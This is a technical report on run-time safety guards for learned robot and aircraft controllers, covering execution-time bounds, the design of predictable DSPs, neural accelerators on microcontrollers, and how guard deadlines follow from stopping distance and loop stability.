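# Fixed-Latency Safety Guards for Learned Controllers: Execution-Time Guarantees from Signal Processors to General-Purpose Hardware

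## Execution-time bounds and guards around learned controllers

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a machine by rules it acquired in training. Nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in every situation, so engineers often place a small, hand-written program called a guard between the controller and the motors of a robot arm or an aircraft. The guard checks each command, then passes, changes or replaces it. The machine keeps moving while the guard computes, so the guard is useful only if it finishes within a time known in advance.

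That requirement connects the subject to the older study of how long a program can take at worst on a given processor. Designers of digital signal processors (DSPs), chips for repeated arithmetic on a stream of samples such as sound, traditionally made this worst-case time easy to determine. Designers of fixed-latency guards hope that a small enough program can have a similar guarantee on its running time, perhaps even on an ordinary computer.

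### One control loop

A sensor measures the machine's state, such as its position, speed and joint angles. The learned controller reads the state and proposes a command. The guard takes both the state and the proposal and outputs the command that goes to the actuator, such as a motor, brake or control surface. The loop then repeats, perhaps hundreds of times a second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement in general form and calls the guard a run time assurance mechanism. The arrangement doesn't depend on what produces the proposal, which could be a network or a person.

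In the best-known case of such a guard, the controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery manoeuvre is simple and every pilot knows it, but it had to start in time.

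Hobbs and colleagues use a model of a car heading straight for a wall, which shows how even the best possible command can fail if it takes effect late. Let the car's maximum braking be one unit of deceleration. At distance *d* from the wall, the car can still stop if its speed is at most √(2*d*), so at distance 2 the limit is a speed of 2. Suppose the car is at distance 2 and moving at speed 2 when the guard orders full braking. If the order takes effect at once, the car stops at the wall. If it takes effect 0.1 time units later, the car is at distance 1.8, where the limit is about 1.90, but it is still moving at 2. It then hits the wall at a speed of about 0.63, nearly a third of its initial speed.

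(Acting very early is no cure. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the F-16 system off.)

How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on its physics. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a mobile robot that must stop within the free space ahead and an arm that must correct a contact before the force grows too large. They also point out that commands that arrive steadily can still be based on old observations. Many robot policies compute a batch of actions at once, which the robot then executes in order. If the computation takes 100 milliseconds and the robot starts a new action every 20 milliseconds, it receives 50 commands a second, but the observation behind them is 100 milliseconds old at the first action, 120 at the second and 140 at the third.

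Safety depends on the reaction time, measured from a change in the physical system to the moment the guard's command takes effect. It includes delays from sensing, communication, queueing and the actuator, as well as the guard's execution time, which is the part the guard's programmer can control most.

### Words for time

A guard's execution time usually varies from run to run because its inputs and the processor's starting state differ. The sketch below follows a diagram in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey of timing-analysis methods by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues. Each # stands for runs that occurred in testing, and each dot stands for a possible run that no test triggered.

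```
how often
  |           ##
  |          ####
  |         #######
  |        ##########
  |       ##############
  |     ####################  .  .    .  .
  +------------------------|------------|-----------|---> time
                        maximum       WCET     execution-time
                        observed                  bound
```

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time the program can take on a given processor, over all inputs and all starting states. Its exact value is usually unknown. The maximum observed execution time is the longest time in a set of test runs. It is less than the WCET unless the tests happened to hit the worst case. An execution-time bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the WCET. Jitter is the variation in latency from one run to the next.

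Wilhelm and colleagues complain that even the research literature often says "worst-case execution time" (WCET) when it means an estimate of it. They also reported that most of industry derived its "bounds" by measurement, which gives the longest observed time and generally underestimates the WCET. Only a method that never underestimates the WCET can support a guarantee. Such a method has to simplify the program and the hardware to make the analysis feasible, and each simplification can raise the bound further above the WCET. A correct bound can therefore be too loose to be useful, such as ten seconds for a guard that never needs more than a millisecond.

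No method can bound the execution time of every program, since that would solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by writing restricted programs, with a stated limit on every loop and any recursion.

A phrase like "the guard is deterministic" can mean any of four properties, and showing that a guard has one does not show that it has the others.

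The first is that the same input always gives the same output. A network with frozen weights can have this property and still take 8 milliseconds on one run and 30 on the next.

A guard with a constant execution time can still miss its deadline. One that takes exactly 5 milliseconds on every run has no jitter, but it always misses a 2-millisecond deadline. Low jitter is still useful in itself because variable response times can degrade a control system and even threaten its stability, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. However, a thousand equal measurements do not prove that the next run will take the same time.

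A guard that must meet a deadline needs a known upper bound on its execution time. For example, a guard may take 0.2 milliseconds on one run and 3 milliseconds on another, but if its bound is 4 milliseconds and it is allotted 5, it always finishes in time.

Benchmarks usually report speed, but a check that is fast on average can still have rare, long delays. For example, a check that averages a tenth of a millisecond might stall for 20 milliseconds once in a million runs. At a thousand checks a second, that is a stall about every 17 minutes. Hardware for neural networks tends towards this pattern. Nesti and colleagues observe that the designers of this hardware, and of the software frameworks that run on it, optimise the average case, and that graphics processors shorten the average response but make delays highly variable.

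### Two forms of guard

The older form is the Simplex architecture, which was not developed for learned controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to replace control software while running. They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last code change had taken the whole process down. Their design runs different programs side by side and keeps a trusted, simpler controller ready to take over. Majority voting among three identical copies does not solve the upgrade problem, because the other two outvote a single upgraded copy, and if two copies get an upgrade with a bug, the system fails. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the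 pendulum stayed up. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Sha later widened the idea. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts in a doctoral dissertation, Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" described switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control system. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the approach with two sorting programs, a slow one that can be proved correct and a fast one that cannot. The fast program rearranges the list through an interface that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items. A single pass then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct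 and arrives within the sum of the timer's setting, the time for the check and the slow program's worst-case time. This bound can be computed without knowing the fast program's execution time, because the timer limits how long it can run.

Control is harder than sorting in one respect, because often nobody can check whether a command is correct. Sha's method instead checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can recover. If so, it allows the command, however odd it looks. The algorithm in Hobbs and colleagues is only a few lines long. It predicts the state one step ahead under the proposed command. If that state lies in the safe set, the algorithm passes the command, and otherwise it applies the backup controller's command. The safe set must be one that the machine never leaves under the backup controller once it starts inside. Every accepted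 command then leads to a state from which the backup still works.

Designs go wrong in the choice of set. A popular shortcut is to simulate the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switch to the backup controller when the simulation shows a collision. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples in which, because of inertia and delay, the backup takes over too late to prevent the collision. The car at distance 1.8 is likewise unrecoverable, although it has not yet hit anything. Switching at the edge of the recoverable states fixes this, but it also forbids some uses of the untrusted controller that would have been safe.

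The second form, the safety filter, intervenes less by choosing the safe command closest to the proposed one. If the network commands hard acceleration towards the wall, a Simplex guard allows it until the last safe moment and then applies the backup controller's full braking. A filter instead reduces the acceleration progressively as the car nears the wall. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. Filtering is smoother but generally needs more computation, because the guard solves an optimisation problem at every step. This is a disadvantage when its execution time must be bounded.

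The filter draws on several lines of research. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a moving system stays inside a set if and only if its motion does not lead outwards at any point on the boundary. Later researchers added a control input and extended the condition to the interior, where the system may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, put such conditions into a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The idea of using a guard to override a learning algorithm has a separate origin. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, credit a 2011 framework by Gillula and Tomlin,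 and build a filter that plans a new escape route at each step before it lets the learner's command through.

### Why a small guard should be easier to verify

The case for both forms is that staying safe is simpler than performing well. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that finding a filter is generally less complex than finding a good controller, because the filter need not steer smoothly or comfortably, or even reach the goal. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof does not get harder as the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the network, which may be the strongest argument when the network changes every few weeks.

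A guard's safety proof applies to a model of the machine and fails where the machine departs from that model. Finding the safe set can also take a great deal of computation; Gao and colleagues note that for grid-based methods the amount grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A guard enforces only the constraints its designer specified, so checks on force and speed won't stop a robot from gently picking up the wrong cup. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

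A proof that the guard's logic is correct does not show that the guard runs on time. Sha listed timeliness as a separate property to verify, alongside protection from the complex component's faults and the correct working of the simple one. The 1995 report had already described the problem of a faulty program that uses more processor cycles than it should, and proposed either counting the cycles or giving the safety unit higher priority. Three decades later, Gao and colleagues write that filters for robot policies must also meet their control deadlines to be effective.

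### The comparison with signal processors

Early timing analysis, as Wilhelm and colleagues describe it, took the duration of each instruction from the processor's manual and assumed that it did not depend on what had run before. The bound for two pieces of code run in sequence was therefore the sum of their bounds. For example, a guard that executes 600 one-cycle arithmetic instructions and 120 two-cycle memory reads takes 840 cycles, or 4.2 microseconds at 200 megahertz, and an engineer can calculate this before running it. DSPs offer this kind of guarantee, and claiming it for a guard involves three separate claims.

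1. *The guard's step count is fixed*, or at least has a fixed maximum. A comparison against a speed limit qualifies easily. A filter that repeats an optimisation step until the answer is good enough does not, unless someone proves how many repetitions it can need or cuts it off.

2. *Each step's time is known.* The manual no longer settles this on a processor with caches (small fast memories that hold recently used data) and pipelines, which overlap the execution of several instructions. Wilhelm and colleagues put the variation in a single instruction's time at up to several orders of magnitude, depending on the state the processor is in. If each of those 120 reads could take 100 cycles, the same guard would need up to 63 microseconds.

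3. *Nothing else on the machine changes either of these.* A guard alone on its chip has this for free. A guard that shares memory with other programs can wait for them, even if its own code and data are the same on every run.

Any one of the premises can fail on its own, and a smaller guard helps mostly with the first. The third is hard to satisfy because the guard is likely to share a chip with the learned controller, which uses memory heavily. Nesti and colleagues put both on one chip to save size, weight and power, running the network under Linux and the guard under a separate real-time operating system. They needed a hypervisor to isolate the two. This layer of software beneath both operating systems divides the cache between them and reserves memory bandwidth for each.

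## How digital signal processors make execution time predictable

The time of each instruction on a DSP is known mainly because designers traditionally left out hardware such as caches and circuits that regroup instructions as they run. This hardware makes ordinary processors faster on average, but it also makes an instruction's time depend on what ran before it.

Signals arrive at a fixed rate, and the chip has to keep up with them. In *DSPs*, a history of these chips, Hays distinguishes this requirement from speed. A program that simulates a circuit should be fast, but finishing late doesn't make it fail. A hospital heart monitor takes only 30 samples a second, which is a slow rate for any processor. Yet if processing each sample took 3 per cent too long, the screen would be about five minutes behind the patient after three hours.

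Processing samples faster than they arrive has little benefit. The textbook chapter *How DSPs are Different from Other Microprocessors* gives the example of a hearing aid that receives 20,000 samples a second. A faster chip than necessary would cost more and use more power, so the engineer needs an accurate execution time to pick the slowest chip that can keep up.

### What each feature removes

Most DSP features serve one calculation, the finite impulse response (FIR) filter, which strengthens or removes parts of a signal. To produce each output, the filter multiplies the latest *N* samples by fixed coefficients and adds the products:

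*y*(*k*) = *c*(0)·*x*(*k*) + *c*(1)·*x*(*k*−1) + … + *c*(*N*−1)·*x*(*k*−*N*+1)

Engineers call each term a tap. The number of taps does not depend on the signal, so execution time is fixed if the hardware takes the same time to process every tap.

Computing a tap takes one multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. Early microprocessors multiplied through a series of shifts and additions, each taking at least one cycle (BDTI, 2000, *The Evolution of DSP Processors*). The first DSP from Bell Labs, which went to manufacture in late 1979, needed four cycles for a multiply-accumulate. Texas Instruments' TMS32010 of 1982 could multiply in one cycle. A fixed-time multiplier also keeps execution time from depending on the numbers being multiplied. The ARM7TDMI, a small general-purpose processor of the 1990s, stopped multiplying early when a number was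 short, so a multiplication took two to five cycles, and programmers with a deadline to meet had to allow for the longest case.

To complete a multiply-accumulate every cycle, a chip must fetch an instruction, a sample and a coefficient in each cycle, but general-purpose processors of the early 1980s had a single connection to memory. DSP designers put instructions and data in separate memories with separate buses, so that fetching an instruction never delays a data read. Many chips also split the data memory in two, so that they could read the sample and the coefficient at the same time. Others kept the few instructions of a loop in a small memory beside the core, which freed the instruction bus to carry coefficients.

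Caches cause the most variation in execution time, according to Weems and Dropsho (1995) in *Real-Time RISC Processing*. On one Silicon Graphics machine of the time, a read took 1 cycle if the data were in the first cache, 10 if they were in the second and 130 if they were in main memory. Conventional DSPs instead have fast on-chip memory, now called scratchpad memory. The program decides what goes into it, so the programmer knows how long each read takes. These DSPs also lack virtual memory, which can turn one read into three because the processor must first look up where the data are stored.

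An ordinary loop uses instructions to count its passes, test the count and jump back. The jump can take longer on the last pass or whenever the processor mispredicts it. A DSP has a hardware counter that repeats the loop without using extra cycles, which BDTI calls zero-overhead looping. Related hardware advances the memory pointers and wraps them round at the end of the sample buffer, so the program needs no test for that either. Hays counted nine instructions per filter tap on a simple general-purpose processor. A multiply-accumulate instruction cut this to seven, automatic pointers to five, wrap-around buffers to four and the loop counter to three. Fetching both operands in parallel with the arithmetic reduced it to one.

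In a pipeline, an instruction may need a result that an earlier instruction has not finished computing. On some DSPs the hardware does not handle this, so the programmer has to put the right number of other instructions between the two. This is tedious, but it makes every cycle visible in the program. In very long instruction word (VLIW) processors, the programmer or compiler likewise decides in advance which instructions run in parallel, and the grouping never changes. A superscalar processor forms the groups in hardware while the program runs, and BDTI points out that it may group the same instructions differently on the first pass through a loop than on later ones.

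A direct memory access (DMA) controller is a small circuit that copies input and output data between devices and memory by itself. Without it, the processor would have to interrupt its calculation to fetch each sample, or wait for a slower device to deliver one.

BDTI attributes most of these features more to speed and cost than to predictability. The clearest exception is the absence of caches and superscalar execution, which BDTI says is because they make deadlines hard to guarantee.

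### A budget of 2,083 cycles

A DSP that runs at 100 MHz and receives 48,000 samples a second, a common rate for professional audio, has 100,000,000 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 2,083 cycles for each sample. If it needs 50 cycles to respond to the new sample, read it and write out the result, it can also run a 2,000-tap filter at one cycle per tap. This uses 2,050 cycles and leaves 33 spare. The filter covers the last 42 milliseconds of sound. For stereo, each channel gets 1,000 taps. At nine one-cycle instructions per tap, only 225 taps would fit. The Bell Labs chip, at 5 MHz and four cycles per tap, could have run at most 26 taps, even if it used every cycle for the filter.

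The engineer can plan for 98 per cent use of the chip only because every tap always takes one cycle. If a single read missed a cache and took 130 cycles, as on the Silicon Graphics machine, processing that sample would take 2,179 cycles. The processor would then start the next sample late and could make up only 33 cycles per sample.

| Output | Due at cycle | Ready at cycle | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
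| 1 | 2,083 | 2,179 | 96 |
| 2 | 4,167 | 4,229 | 62 |
| 3 | 6,250 | 6,279 | 29 |
| 4 | 8,333 | 8,329 | on time |

One slow read has made three outputs late. Each time, the converter that drives the loudspeaker has no new value to play and may repeat the old one, which a listener can hear as a click. If processing overran on every sample, the queue of waiting samples would grow until it filled the memory and the system began to lose data.

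Programmers can reduce this problem by processing samples in blocks. A DMA controller collects 64 samples in one buffer while the processor works through the previous 64 in another. The spare cycles add up to about 2,130 per block, enough to absorb 16 such misses. But the first sample in each block waits 1.3 milliseconds before the processor starts on it. Listeners don't notice this delay in a music player, but in a guard it adds directly to the reaction time.

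Guards usually have more time to process each input than audio filters do. A guard that checks 1,000 commands a second on this chip would have 100,000 cycles for each command.

### Faster chips that were harder to predict

By the mid-1990s engineers were using DSPs in many real-time systems that processed no signals at all, because it was easy to work out how long a program would take on them. Weems and Dropsho describe how engineers picked algorithms that had known execution times, or that improved an answer step by step and could stop after any step with a usable result. The engineers then scheduled these in a fixed order and showed that every deadline would be met. One application with such deadlines was an advanced jet engine that could explode if it did not receive correct control inputs every 20 to 50 milliseconds.

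DSP systems were predictable but rigid, since a change in one algorithm's timing could force engineers to rework the whole schedule. DSPs also lacked the memory protection that an operating system needs to keep programs apart, and compilers made poor use of their unusual instruction sets. Weems and Dropsho therefore judged them unsuitable for newer real-time systems. Developers had moved to Intel's i860, a general-purpose chip that let them bypass some of the features that make execution time vary, but Intel was discontinuing it. The likely replacement, the PowerPC, was much harder to predict. If its worst case was ten times slower than its average, a designer who planned for the worst case might leave 90 per cent of the chip's capacity unused.

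Blalock, an engineer at BDTI, reported in *Microprocessors Outperform DSPs 2:1* (1996) that some general-purpose processors beat dedicated DSPs at signal processing by more than a factor of two. On a standard frequency-analysis test, a 200 MHz PowerPC 604e was faster than every floating-point DSP. But its execution time could depend on the data. Storing a number could take up to 23 extra cycles if the number was so close to zero that it needed a special format. This happened rarely, so it was easy to miss in testing. Blalock warned that such effects could make the worst case ten times longer than the typical one. Programmers could turn the special format off and let tiny numbers become zero, but they first had to know about the problem. No cycle-accurate simulator was generally available for the 604e, though nearly every DSP came with one.

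Two of the general-purpose chips in the same study were very predictable. Hitachi's SH-DSP used on-chip memory instead of caches, and IDT's R4650 let the programmer lock chosen contents into its cache. Both started one instruction at a time, did not predict branches and had no instructions whose time depended on the data. The SH-DSP was also competitive in speed at only 40 MHz. The predictability came from these design choices, which other kinds of chip can share, so a guard may not need a DSP.

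### Where DSPs lose predictability

DSP makers also wanted speed. Texas Instruments' C62xx, a VLIW design from the late 1990s, could start eight instructions at once, but it dropped the zero-overhead loop and had 11 pipeline stages, compared with six in the earlier C54xx. Hays writes that programmers could still know a program's timing before running it, but often only after careful profiling and repeated rewriting.

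DSPs later gained caches as well. *Dealing with determinism in DSPs with pipelines and caches* (Olivadoti, 2002), written by a marketing specialist at the DSP maker Analog Devices, admits that pipelines and caches can both stall a program unpredictably. It recommends locking important code into the cache and using tools that display each stall and cache miss. Locking is the stronger remedy because locked code stays in the cache whatever else runs, while the tools show only what happened in past runs. The article also defines determinism as being able to tell "with high probability" how long a task takes, which is weaker than an execution-time bound.

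Even without a cache, timing can depend on where the data are stored. A typical memory bank serves one read per cycle. If the samples and coefficients are in the same bank, each tap needs two cycles and the 2,000-tap filter needs 4,000, almost twice its budget. The delay is the same on every run, so it causes no jitter, but an unrelated change to the program can introduce it by moving an array.

Execution time also depends on which memory holds the code. This is true even of the C28x, the DSP core in Texas Instruments' C2000 motor controllers, which has no caches. In Texas Instruments' *Real-time Benchmarks Showcasing C2000™ Control MCU's Optimized Signal Chain* (2021), one motor-control loop took 529 cycles on average when its code was in the chip's working memory and 648 when it was in flash, the slower memory that keeps a program when the power is off. On a second controller with faster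 flash, the figures were 537 and 582. Timing a guard in working memory can therefore underestimate how long it will take when it ships in flash.

Interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work to run an urgent routine, also add delay. On the C28x, Texas Instruments measured an average of 49 cycles from the trigger to the first line of the routine. The minimum was 47: 2 for the trigger, 8 for sampling the input, 14 for the processor to respond and 23 to save the work in progress. The delay can exceed this minimum because the processor may first have to finish an instruction. Texas Instruments (2021) explains elsewhere that the core discards instructions in the early stages of its pipeline when an interrupt arrives and fetches them again afterwards, so the interrupted program loses time too.

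Other interrupts can cause a larger delay. By default, a new request on the C28x waits until the current routine has finished. Texas Instruments presents this as a way to keep each routine's timing consistent, but it does so only once the routine has started. If a communications routine takes 600 cycles, a guard that normally starts within about 50 cycles may have to wait about 650. The C28x's companion processor, the control law accelerator, starts in 17 cycles because it has no interrupted work to save.

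DMA transfers can also slow the processor down, because they share its memory. When a transfer and the processor need the same bank in the same cycle, one has to wait. If it is always the processor, and it waits one cycle for each word transferred, then moving one sample in and one out uses at most 2 of the example filter's 33 spare cycles. A transfer of 512 words into the bank that holds the coefficients could delay the filter by 512 cycles. The engineer can bound this simple form of interference by counting the words, provided that someone has listed every transfer that can happen while the filter runs.

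### Neural accelerators beside a DSP core

The C28x is still on sale, and some versions now include hardware for running neural networks. Texas Instruments' *New TI MCUs enable edge AI and industry-leading real-time control* (2024) introduced the F28P55x series as the first real-time controllers with a built-in neural processing unit. Texas Instruments (2025) promotes one of them as combining "deterministic control" with on-chip machine learning. A learned controller and its guard could therefore run on the same DSP-derived chip if the network is small enough.

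Siddappa, Eskandari and colleagues, in *Neural-Network Processing Unit (NPU) Guide*, published by Texas Instruments in February 2026, list "deterministic execution" among the accelerator's capabilities. They trained small networks with two hidden layers to compute the sine of an angle, then timed them on the chip's main processor and on the accelerator.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Main processor | Accelerator |
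|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.022 ms | 0.025 ms |
| 64 | 0.271 ms | 0.215 ms |
| 128 | 1.012 ms | 0.712 ms |

The benchmarks give one latency for each network, with no minimum or maximum, so they show speed but not jitter or an execution-time bound. Latency may well vary little, because a network of this kind performs the same integer operations whatever the input. However, each run also involves setting up DMA transfers and collecting the result, and the network's working data must be in memory shared with the main processor. A bound would have to include the worst delay that this sharing can cause.

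Even the speedup needs checking for each network. Siddappa and colleagues mention speedups of up to 70 times, and Texas Instruments (2026) promises latencies five to ten times lower than in software for convolutional networks, a type common in image and signal recognition. The sine networks are simpler, and the largest ran only 1.4 times faster on the accelerator. The smallest ran slower, because moving the data took more time than the faster arithmetic saved. The middle one took 0.215 milliseconds, which is about ten sample periods in the audio example.

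A newer DSP core, the C29, comes with more specific timing promises. *The C29 CPU* (Langadi, Chang and Rao, 2024) advertises "deterministic execution without cached memories" and a special interrupt that saves the work in progress in a fixed number of cycles, whereas saving it in software can take a variable number. The core can also isolate programs from one another, which would help protect a guard. But Texas Instruments' *NPU Device Deployment* lists no neural accelerator on the controllers that use this core.

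Texas Instruments has also put the accelerator in chips without a DSP core, launching two such families in March 2026. TI executive Amichai Ron told Dallas Innovates that the company's invention of the DSP had laid the groundwork for them (*TI Debuts New Microcontrollers With ‘TinyEngine’ Neural Processing Units for Edge AI*). One of the families uses a general-purpose core, the Arm Cortex-M33, so the C28x's timing measurements do not apply to it.

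The example program in Siddappa and colleagues' guide starts the network and then loops, with no time limit, until the accelerator signals that it has finished. That is harmless for drawing a sine wave on an oscilloscope. On a robot, if the signal never came, the program would wait forever, and a guard placed after the loop would never run. Sha's sorting program avoided this problem by putting a timer on the untrusted part. A guard on the F28P55x could likewise start from its own timer and treat a missing network output as a rejected command.

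## Setting the guard's deadline and planning for a missed one

A guard's deadline depends mainly on how far the machine travels before it can stop. For example, a warehouse robot that drives at *v* = 1.5 m/s and brakes at *a* = 2 m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) ≈ 0.56 m to stop once the brakes act. With a reaction time of 100 milliseconds, it travels another 0.15 m before braking starts, for a total of 0.71 m. If a single run of the guard takes 150 milliseconds longer than usual, the robot travels 0.23 m further, for a total of 0.94 m.

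An engineer can turn the calculation round to get a deadline. If the robot detects obstacles at a distance *D*, its reaction time *R* must satisfy

*R* ≤ (*D* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*

For *D* = 0.8 m, the reaction time limit is 158 milliseconds, so the usual 100 milliseconds is short enough. In the delayed run, the reaction time is 250 milliseconds and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.74 m/s. An engineer who can't rule out such delays has to use a longer-range sensor or limit the robot's speed to about 1.35 m/s. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) applies the same rule to a drone inside a virtual fence. The worst delay between sensing the drone's position and correcting its movement must be shorter than the time left to stop it at the fence.

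The formula assumes that the robot holds its speed until the brakes act, but a learned controller may be accelerating it. An acceleration of 1 m/s² would mean the robot was moving faster when braking began, and would lower the limit from 158 to 102 milliseconds.

If the obstacle is a person, the detection distance must also allow for their movement. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for positioning devices such as light curtains, uses an overall response time, measured from when the device detects someone to when the machine has reached the intended lower risk. This includes the time the machine takes to stop. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, the required distance is the person's approach speed multiplied by this time, plus several supplements and, for a moving machine,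 the distance the machine covers. The robot reacts for 0.1 seconds and brakes for 0.75, so at the standard's walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person could walk 1.36 m towards it while it covers 0.71 m. It would have to detect the person at 2.07 m, before any supplements. The 150-millisecond delay adds 0.47 m to the distance, twice as much as with a stationary obstacle.

Pilz adds that engineers can calculate the response time or measure it, and that a measured value is the highest of ten measurements. That may be adequate for a mechanical brake, which behaves much the same each time. For software, it is only a maximum observed execution time, and ten runs would almost certainly miss a stall that happens once in a million runs.

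### Where the reaction time goes

The guard's computation may be a small part of the reaction time. The table gives one possible breakdown of the robot's 100 milliseconds when an obstacle appears at the worst moment.

| Part of the reaction time | Up to | Running total | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data: wait for the next camera image | 30 ms | 30 ms | 4.5 cm |
| Sensor data: processing and transfer | 20 ms | 50 ms | 7.5 cm |
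| Wait for the guard's next control step | 20 ms | 70 ms | 10.5 cm |
| Guard execution | 5 ms | 75 ms | 11.3 cm |
| Delivery of the command to the brakes | 5 ms | 80 ms | 12 cm |
| Delay in the brakes | 20 ms | 100 ms | 15 cm |

The camera takes an image every 30 milliseconds, so an obstacle that appears one millisecond after an image isn't captured for another 29. The average wait is 15 milliseconds, but the deadline has to allow for the full 30. A similar delay can occur at the guard, which runs every 20 milliseconds on its own clock. If a processed image arrives just after the guard has read its inputs, the guard doesn't use it until its next run, 20 milliseconds later. Until then it works from the previous image, which is 70 milliseconds old by the end of that wait.

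Engineers therefore can't just add up the computing times. *End-to-end Analysis and Design of a Drone Flight Controller* (2018) points out that each stage added to a chain of programs brings a scheduling delay that depends on the order in which the stages run. The sum of every stage's period and worst-case response time is a safe and simple upper limit, which *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) uses for ROS 2, a common software framework for robots.

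In the table, doubling the guard's speed would save 2.5 milliseconds, while starting the guard whenever an image is ready, instead of on its own clock, would save up to 20 milliseconds. *Ensuring Data Freshness in Multi-Rate Task Chains Scheduling* (2026) gets a similar benefit by instead delaying the programs that produce data, so that they finish just before another program needs the result.

A fast guard doesn't help much if its observations come from a slow neural network. If the network takes 100 milliseconds per image and processes one image at a time, each observation is 200 milliseconds old by the time the next one replaces it. A guard that runs 1,000 times a second would check 100 commands in a row against the same observation. The robot travels 0.30 m in 200 milliseconds, and when obstacles are visible only at 0.8 m, its total time budget is just 158 milliseconds. A faster guard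 can't fix this. The robot has to drive more slowly or detect obstacles from further away, or the guard needs a simpler sensor of its own, such as a laser rangefinder.

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a small network on the robot gives quick, rough estimates and a larger one in the cloud gives better but later ones. Because communication delays vary, the guard should check the time stamp on each observation. It can subtract the distance the robot may have covered since the observation, and treat any observation older than a set limit as missing.

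Delivery can also take far longer than the check. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) measured delivery time in a 5G mobile network with simulated radio links. One program enlarged the share of radio capacity reserved for urgent traffic, while another cut the total capacity to save energy. A guard, which they call an arbiter, checked each proposed change. Over 750 measurements, delivering an approved change to the base station took between 216.6 and 338.9 milliseconds, with a median of 264.7. They describe the arbiter's computing time as negligible but give no figure for it. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel 0.40 m during the median delivery.

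The figure doesn't transfer to robots, or even to other networks. The arbiter delivered each change by writing a file that the base station's software reloaded periodically, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a production system would need new measurements. They call delivery the bottleneck, but they estimate that it was a small part of a loop of about seven seconds, five of which were the interval between decisions.

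### Delay and stability

In the same experiment, the two programs kept undoing each other's changes. Each acted on old measurements, so it kept adjusting in the same direction after it had already changed enough. The arbiter blocked further changes to a setting for eight seconds after each change, long enough for the effect to appear in the measurements. Together with its other checks, this reduced the swings in total capacity from 8.4 units to 0.4.

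Any feedback loop can oscillate in this way if the delay is long enough. A loop's delay margin is the extra delay it can take before it becomes unstable. For example, the robot might correct a position error by driving back at a speed of *k* times the error, with each correction acting *T* seconds late. The error dies out only if *kT* < π/2. With *k* = 5 per second, the robot begins to overshoot its target at a delay of about 74 milliseconds, and at 314 milliseconds or more, the swings no longer die out. A gentler controller with half the *k* could take twice the delay.

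A guard uses some of this margin even if it never rejects a command, because every command passes through it. Its deadline has to be short enough for both the stopping distance and the stability of the loop, and either can be the tighter limit.

### Allowing for delay in the check

The check must also account for the delay. A safety filter often uses a control barrier function, whose value *h* is zero or more as long as the machine is safe. The filter allows only commands under which *h* falls no faster than a rate α times *h*.

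Let *h* be the robot's distance from an obstacle, let α be 2 per second, and suppose the robot follows speed commands exactly. At 0.6 m, the filter allows an approach speed of up to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 m/s. But if the command takes effect 100 milliseconds after the measurement and stays in force for another 20 milliseconds, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s may be up to 0.18 m closer by the end. The filter should therefore subtract 0.18 m from the measured distance, which lowers the limit to 2 × 0.42 = 0.84 m/s. The lower limit is safe whatever command the robot was following in the meantime, but the robot starts to slow down at 0.93 m instead of 0.75 m and stops 0.18 m short of the obstacle.

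Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, uses the same product of top speed and delay to limit the error from late position reports. When two robots approach each other, their speeds add. In Malik's example, two robots with a top speed of 1 m/s must stay 1 m apart for the next 0.35 seconds whatever they do, so the filter keeps them 1.7 m apart.

Some filters check *h* only at the sampling times. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) starts from the rule that each new value of *h* must be at least a fixed fraction γ of the previous one. After *k* steps, *h* is at least γ*ᵏ* times its starting value, so it can never become negative at a sampling time. The rule does not cover the time between samples. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a margin to the condition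 to cover this time. The aim is to keep the margin small, because larger margins require stronger control inputs.

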